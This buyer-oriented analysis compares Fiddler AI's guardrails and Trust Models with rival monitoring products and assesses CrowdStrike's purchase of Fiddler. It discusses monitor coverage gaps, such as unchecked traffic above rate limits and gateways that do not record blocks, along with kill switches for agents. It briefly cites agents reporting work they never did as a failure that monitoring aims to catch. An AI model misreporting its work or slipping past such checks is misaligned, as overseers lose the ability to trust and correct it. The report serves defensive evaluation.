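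Fiddler AI publishes its cost formulas in its *TCO Calculator for Evaluations*. The cost of an outside judge is the number of traces scored times the number of metrics times the price of the tokens. Fiddler counts 70% of each trace's tokens at the judge's input price and 30% at its output price. For the Trust Models, the only cost is graphics processors (GPUs) at $0.8048 an hour, or about $7,050 a year each. One GPU can score 864,000 pieces of text a day.

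The table applies these formulas to traces of 2,000 tokens, each scored on three metrics. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the cheapest of the nine judges in the calculator, and Claude Opus 4.7 is the most expensive.

| Cost per year | 5,000 traces a day | 100,000 traces a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fiddler, all traces | $7,050 | $7,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all traces | $2,081 | $41,610 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 10% of traces | $208 | $4,161 |
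| Claude Opus 4.7, all traces | $120,450 | $2,409,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 10% of traces | $12,045 | $240,900 |

The 98% figure is therefore a best case that requires the most expensive judge and a GPU that is busy around the clock. At the lower volume, Fiddler costs more than the cheapest judge, even if the judge scores every trace, and Fiddler AI concedes that outside judges may cost less for small deployments. At the higher volume, Fiddler has a strong case if the customer wants to score every trace, because the cheapest judge would cost about six times as much as Fiddler.

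The formula also overstates the cost of the judges. In the calculator, output tokens cost at least four times as much as input tokens. But a judge takes the whole trace as input, including the part the agent wrote, and outputs only a short verdict. For a trace of 50,000 tokens and a verdict of 200, one call to Opus 4.7 would cost about 26 cents, not the 55 cents the formula gives. With this correction, Fiddler's best case falls only from 98% to about 96%, but Flash-Lite at 10% sampling becomes less than half the price of a fully used Fiddler GPU. A buyer can largely correct for this by setting the calculator's split close to 100% input. A judge that reasons at length before answering would cost more.

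Fiddler is right that a sample can miss rare, serious failures, but its estimate of their cost is much weaker. By default, the estimate assumes that one trace in 10,000 contains an incident, that each incident costs $25,000, and that an outside judge misses every incident outside its sample. At 5,000 traces a day and 10% sampling, this adds $4.1 million a year to the cost of using the judge, far more than any cost in the table. Fiddler sets its own figure at zero because its models score every trace, but scoring a trace doesn't guarantee that the model detects the problem. If the Trust Models missed 6% of incidents, as in the earlier illustration, the same method would add about $274,000 a year to Fiddler's cost. The method also assumes that detection prevents the whole loss, although monitoring often finds a failure after it has reached the customer.

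The calculator also leaves out platform fees on both sides and the cost of a spare GPU in case one fails. Future AGI, a competitor with its own calculator, objects that it omits engineering labor and data storage, among other things. Fiddler's headline for the models includes the word "free," but the company's *How API Cost Distorts AI Agent ROI* acknowledges that they carry a fixed computing cost.

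The judges' prices date from May 2026, and Fiddler has since stopped offering the Gemini 2.5 models for new set-ups, so a buyer should enter current prices. The buyer should also compare accuracy, because the calculator treats verdicts from a small Trust Model and from Opus 4.7 as equally good, and Fiddler has published no test showing that they are.

### Calls to outside models

Fiddler AI says that the Trust Models run "with no external API calls," but some of its other scores still need them. Fiddler's list of enrichments shows that the same four scores use OpenAI as in 2024, including one of the two for faithfulness. The list is undated, but it uses the name Centor, so it must date from May 2026 or later. Fiddler AI's *LLM Observability Metrics* also describes that faithfulness score as produced by an OpenAI model.

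Fiddler can reply that these scores are optional and being phased out. Fiddler AI's *LLM-Based Metrics* lists them under "Legacy LLM Monitoring," and the system that feeds them stops working on January 31, 2027. In the newer system, customers can avoid calls to outside LLM providers by running the same kinds of judges on a model that Fiddler hosts. Fiddler now recommends Ministral 3 8B, a general-purpose model from the French company Mistral.

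The speed and cost figures for the small models may not apply to these hosted judges, because the judges also generate explanations. In July 2026 Fiddler AI reported that it had cut the response times of its ready-made judges on Ministral by 50% to 81%, but it didn't give the new times.

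## Choosing among vendors: rivals, reception and the sale to CrowdStrike

A company considering Fiddler may already pay another supplier for something similar. Arize AI specializes in evaluating and tracing LLM applications. Datadog and Grafana sell general monitoring software and have added AI features to it. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft offer filters with the models they host. NeMo Guardrails is an open framework that can run checks from several suppliers, including Fiddler.

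### The alternatives

Arize competes most directly with Fiddler's monitoring and tracing. It sells a managed service, Arize AX, and offers Phoenix, an open-source tool that teams can host themselves, according to Arize AI's *Agent Observability, Evaluation & Improvement Platform*. The shop in the earlier example could use Phoenix to see which refund policy its chatbot had read. Arize's trace format builds on OpenTelemetry, the open standard that Fiddler also accepts, so a team that switches between the two companies should be able to keep much of its recording code.

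Arize AI's *Designing realtime guardrails* says that "Arize AX doesn't block requests — your app does." This is closer to Fiddler's approach than it sounds, since a direct call to Fiddler also returns only a result. Arize AI also documents guards that can replace a failed message with a default response, try again or block it. It advises running fast fixed rules first and sending only unclear cases to an LLM judge, which takes 100 to 1,000 times as long as a simple text-matching rule. Fiddler's small models would fit between the two, which is the best argument for paying for them.

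On paper, Datadog looks stronger than Fiddler against attacks. Datadog's *AI Guard* describes a guardrail product in which a fast classifier screens each conversation and passes suspicious ones to a large language model. Datadog puts the typical time at under 100 ms, a self-reported figure like Fiddler's. The product evaluates the full conversation, so it may catch an attack spread over five messages. Fiddler's safety check would need the application to combine those messages first. Datadog has also verified detection in a dozen languages, including Spanish and Arabic, whereas Fiddler's guardrails support only English.

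Datadog processes every AI Guard evaluation in the United States, wherever the customer keeps its other data, and doesn't offer the product on its government sites. AI Guard only monitors until a team turns blocking on. Each customer can send 700 requests a minute unless Datadog raises the limit. Above the limit, Datadog's ready-made integrations let calls through unchecked.

AI Guard also wouldn't have stopped the chatbot that promised a refund after 40 days, because none of its 11 attack categories covers false statements. Datadog has a template for detecting hallucinations, but it uses an LLM judge to score recorded traffic, so the customer would already have read the promise. A team runs such judges through its own account with a model provider, according to Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators*, and would normally pay that provider for each call. Fiddler calls this cost the "Evaluation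 Trust Tax." Without a judge, a team can start with only the two ready-made checks that Datadog's *Managed Evaluators* lists, one for sensitive data and one for replies in the wrong language.

Grafana's *Set up guards* describes guards that run before the application calls the model and can block a prompt, redact private data or filter out dangerous tool calls. They can't catch a false promise in the chatbot's reply, because the chatbot hasn't written it yet. For replies, Grafana's *GenAI evaluations* describes checks for hallucination, bias and toxicity that use an OpenAI or Anthropic model as the judge. Grafana therefore suits a team that already uses its dashboards and worries mostly about what users type.

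The case for a cloud provider's filters is convenience. If an application already runs on Amazon's cloud, its text is there too, so using the Bedrock guardrails requires no new supplier and probably no new security review. Bedrock and Azure both check for jailbreaks, toxicity and unfaithful answers, and Bedrock came close to Fiddler on jailbreaks even in Fiddler's own benchmark. IBM also runs a cloud. Unlike Fiddler's faithfulness guardrail, IBM's *Real-Time Guardrails* includes a check on whether the response addresses the question, so it could block an accurate summary of the wrong section of a policy.

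NeMo Guardrails gives a team the most control. The team can read the code, run it on its own machines and replace one check with another without rebuilding the application, but it also has to choose, test and maintain the checks. If one of them is Fiddler's, the text still goes wherever Fiddler's service runs. A team that likes Fiddler's models but doesn't want to depend on the company could call them through NeMo and keep a second check ready.

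Some failures can be prevented without a scoring model. Arcjet, which sells a competing product, argues in a comparison with Datadog that enforcing some rules requires facts that only the application has, such as the refund limit for a customer's plan. The argument serves Arcjet's interests, but it is right and also applies to Fiddler. If the shop's chatbot can issue refunds, one line of ordinary code that compares the delivery date with the 30-day limit will stop an improper payment, even if the chatbot promised it.

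| Supplier | Where the text goes | What scores it | What it can block | Is the code open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | Customer's own cloud, or Fiddler's | Trust Models, fixed rules, LLM judges | Prompts and replies, through a gateway or the customer's code | No |
| Arize | Arize's service, or the customer's machines with Phoenix, plus a model provider if the judge is an outside model | LLM judges, fixed rules | Prompts and replies, through the customer's code | Phoenix is, AX isn't |
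| Datadog | Datadog in the US for AI Guard, a model provider for judges | Classifier and LLM for attacks, LLM judges for quality | Attacks and data leaks, but not hallucinations | No |
| Grafana | Grafana Cloud, plus a model provider for judges | LLM judges, fixed rules | Prompts and tool calls, before the model runs | Partly |
| Bedrock and Azure | The provider's cloud | The provider's models | Prompts and replies | No |
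| NeMo Guardrails | Wherever the chosen checks run | Any check the team adds | Prompts and replies | Yes |

### Fiddler's pitch

Fiddler argues against these rivals that one platform can cover everything. Fiddler AI's *Enterprise AI Observability and Security* describes its product as an "all-in-one platform" for predictive models and LLM applications, and the company has since added agents. In 2025 Fiddler counted more than 50 metrics for language models and 30 for predictive ones.

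The platform is a natural fit for a bank, which may have a credit model, a fraud model and a chatbot, and whose compliance department has to show auditors that all three are monitored. Keeping the records in one place saves that department work. A start-up whose only AI system is a chatbot doesn't need the platform's tools for predictive models, and would do better to compare suppliers only on what they offer for chatbots.

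Scoring text inside the customer's own environment matters most to organizations that can't freely send it elsewhere, such as hospitals, banks and government agencies. Datadog's AI Guard is a poor fit for many of them. Fiddler can keep text in-house, but so would Phoenix with a self-hosted judge, and Arcjet's list of alternatives includes Lakera, a guardrail product with a self-hosted option. Fiddler's advantage is its ready-made small model, which checks faithfulness quickly on the customer's own hardware. Fiddler belongs on the shortlist for a company that needs to block unsupported answers in English and can't let the text leave. The case for Datadog is stronger if the company mainly fears attacks or serves customers in several languages.

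Buyers should ignore Fiddler AI's April 2025 advertising claim that the Trust Models are "50% more accurate". The company didn't name what it had compared them with, and the largest lead in its benchmark that month, over Azure on toxicity, was about 18% by F1.

### Customers, investors and the press

The public evidence from customers is more about Fiddler's older product than its guardrails. Kevin Alvero, chief compliance officer of the advertising measurement company IAS, provides two testimonials. In one, on Fiddler's page promoting its guardrails and Trust Models, Alvero praises the customizable monitoring, dashboards, automated alerts and ability to produce audit evidence. In the other, Alvero says IAS wants to put more of its models on the platform so that managers and auditors can find everything in one place.

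These are believable reasons to buy monitoring software, and they support Fiddler's pitch to compliance departments. But Alvero doesn't mention guardrails, false alarms or blocked attacks. A reader who sees the first testimonial next to an advertisement for "the fastest guardrails in the industry" could easily mistake it for an endorsement of the guardrails.

Arize AI's testimonials are closer to the current market but no more rigorous. On its home page, an engineer at PagerDuty calls real-time evaluation "crucial" to developing the company's agents, and one at Wayfair describes relying on Arize for development before launch and debugging afterwards, but neither gives any figures. Because a supplier chooses which customers to quote, testimonials can show that somebody uses a product for a certain purpose but not how well it works compared with another.

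Funding is even weaker evidence. The investors who put $30 million into Fiddler in January 2026 expected the company to grow, but they may have been counting on general demand for agent monitoring, or on a sale like the one that followed ten months later.

Press coverage of the guardrails mostly repeats Fiddler's claims. Deutscher (2026), in *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*, reports that the models add less than 80 ms to each request, but attributes the figure to Fiddler and doesn't test it.

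Fiddler sold monitoring for about seven years before it launched guardrails, so favorable analyst rankings and user reviews may come from people who have never used the guardrails. A buyer should check the date of each one and which product the reviewer used. The buyer should also ask Fiddler for a reference customer that uses the guardrails to block live traffic, because that customer will know their false-alarm rate.

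### The sale to CrowdStrike

On November 3, 2026, the security company CrowdStrike announced that it had agreed to buy Fiddler. It did not disclose the price, but The Wall Street Journal reported $400 million, according to Otto (2026) in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode, adding AI observability and testing*. CrowdStrike plans to sell Fiddler's technology as Falcon Observe, part of its Falcon security platform. It is also buying Dreadnode, which attacks customers' AI systems to find weaknesses before launch, for a reported $95 million.

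CrowdStrike reasons that ordinary security software can miss an agent's failures because it looks for intruders, stolen passwords and forbidden programs. An agent can log in with valid credentials, use only the tools its owner approved and still make a bad decision or report work it never did. If the shop's refund agent pays out on last year's policy, every login is legitimate, and only a record of what the agent read and did would reveal the mistake.

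George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, calls Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent." *CrowdStrike’s 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) covers a keynote in which Kurtz argued that a company can't answer a regulator's question about an agent by blaming the model, and has to explain what the agent did and why. A company can realistically explain what the agent did, but explaining why is harder because a trace gives the steps that led to a decision, and an engineer still has to work out the cause from them.

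CrowdStrike (2026) goes further and promises that customers will be able to prove an agent stayed within its task. That would require a complete record, but Fiddler's trace currently contains only what the customer's software sends, and some gateways leave no record of what they blocked.

The comparison with a flight recorder also suggests that CrowdStrike wants Fiddler mainly for its tracing. CrowdStrike announced a separate AI Kill Switch for stopping agents on the same day. A guardrail automatically blocks one message, whereas Deutscher describes the kill switch as letting a person shut down an entire agent, cut off its network access and keep it from restarting.

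Otto reports that CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash, with some stock that it will deliver gradually as conditions are met. CrowdStrike expects to complete the purchase and release Falcon Observe in the fourth quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, which ends on January 31, 2027. The deal was still pending on November 17, and there appears to have been no report of its completion by early December.

On November 16 Fiddler announced a collaboration with the chipmaker AMD, whose processors can run AI applications while Fiddler's software monitors them. EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026) notes that AMD named no customer deployment and gave no launch date, performance results or costs. The announcement is therefore not yet a reason to choose Fiddler. A company with AMD hardware should ask whether the Trust Models run on AMD's graphics processors,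 and how fast, because Fiddler's cost argument depends on how much text each processor can score.

### What the sale could change

Any effect on existing customers can still only be inferred. The most obvious benefit is financial security. CrowdStrike's operations brought in $665 million of cash in the quarter ended October 31, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). That is more than the reported price of Fiddler. A bank that hesitated to rely on a start-up may be happier with CrowdStrike.

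Customers that use Fiddler for predictive models probably have the most to worry about. CrowdStrike's stated plans for Falcon Observe concern agents, and checking a credit model for drift has little to do with security. CrowdStrike may well keep the older product, since it brings in revenue and regulated customers, but it has less reason than Fiddler had to improve it.

Fiddler's guardrails may face competition inside CrowdStrike, which agreed to buy Pangea in 2025. CrowdStrike says Pangea's product inspects prompts, responses and agent activity for malicious instructions and sensitive data. This overlaps with Fiddler's checks for safety, PII and secrets, and companies rarely maintain two products for the same job indefinitely. The faithfulness check seems less likely to be dropped because CrowdStrike's description of Pangea doesn't mention anything similar.

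CrowdStrike will also be busy with Zscaler, a network security company it agreed on November 23 to buy for about $43.9 billion in stock, roughly 110 times the reported price of Fiddler. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) lists regulatory review and integration among the risks. The deal could slow work on the Fiddler purchase, or CrowdStrike might leave Fiddler alone for a while, which some of Fiddler's customers would welcome.

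Fiddler's independence was part of its appeal, because it sold monitoring and not the AI systems it monitored. CrowdStrike sells its own AI models and agent software under the name SafeMind, so a customer that uses both Fiddler and SafeMind would be relying on CrowdStrike to report its own mistakes. Kurtz has also said that what Dreadnode learns from its tests will make SafeMind's model stronger. He was not talking about Fiddler's data, but a customer whose traces contain private conversations should get a written promise that CrowdStrike won't train on them.

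Moving to another specialist may not solve the problem for long. According to Arcjet, the security company Check Point now owns Lakera, and SentinelOne owns Prompt Security, another guardrail maker. Open tools give better protection, since a team can keep running its copy of NeMo Guardrails or Phoenix no matter who owns the company behind it.

A customer that wants to stay with Fiddler can still make it easier to leave later. Trace data in OpenTelemetry format should be fairly portable, but a threshold of 0.5 on a Trust Model's score can't be reused in Datadog or Bedrock. Keeping the labeled examples used to set thresholds outside Fiddler's platform would let the team tune and test a replacement in days. Before renewing, the customer should also ask whether it will need a Falcon subscription, whether it can still run the models in its own cloud, and how long CrowdStrike will support its current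 version.
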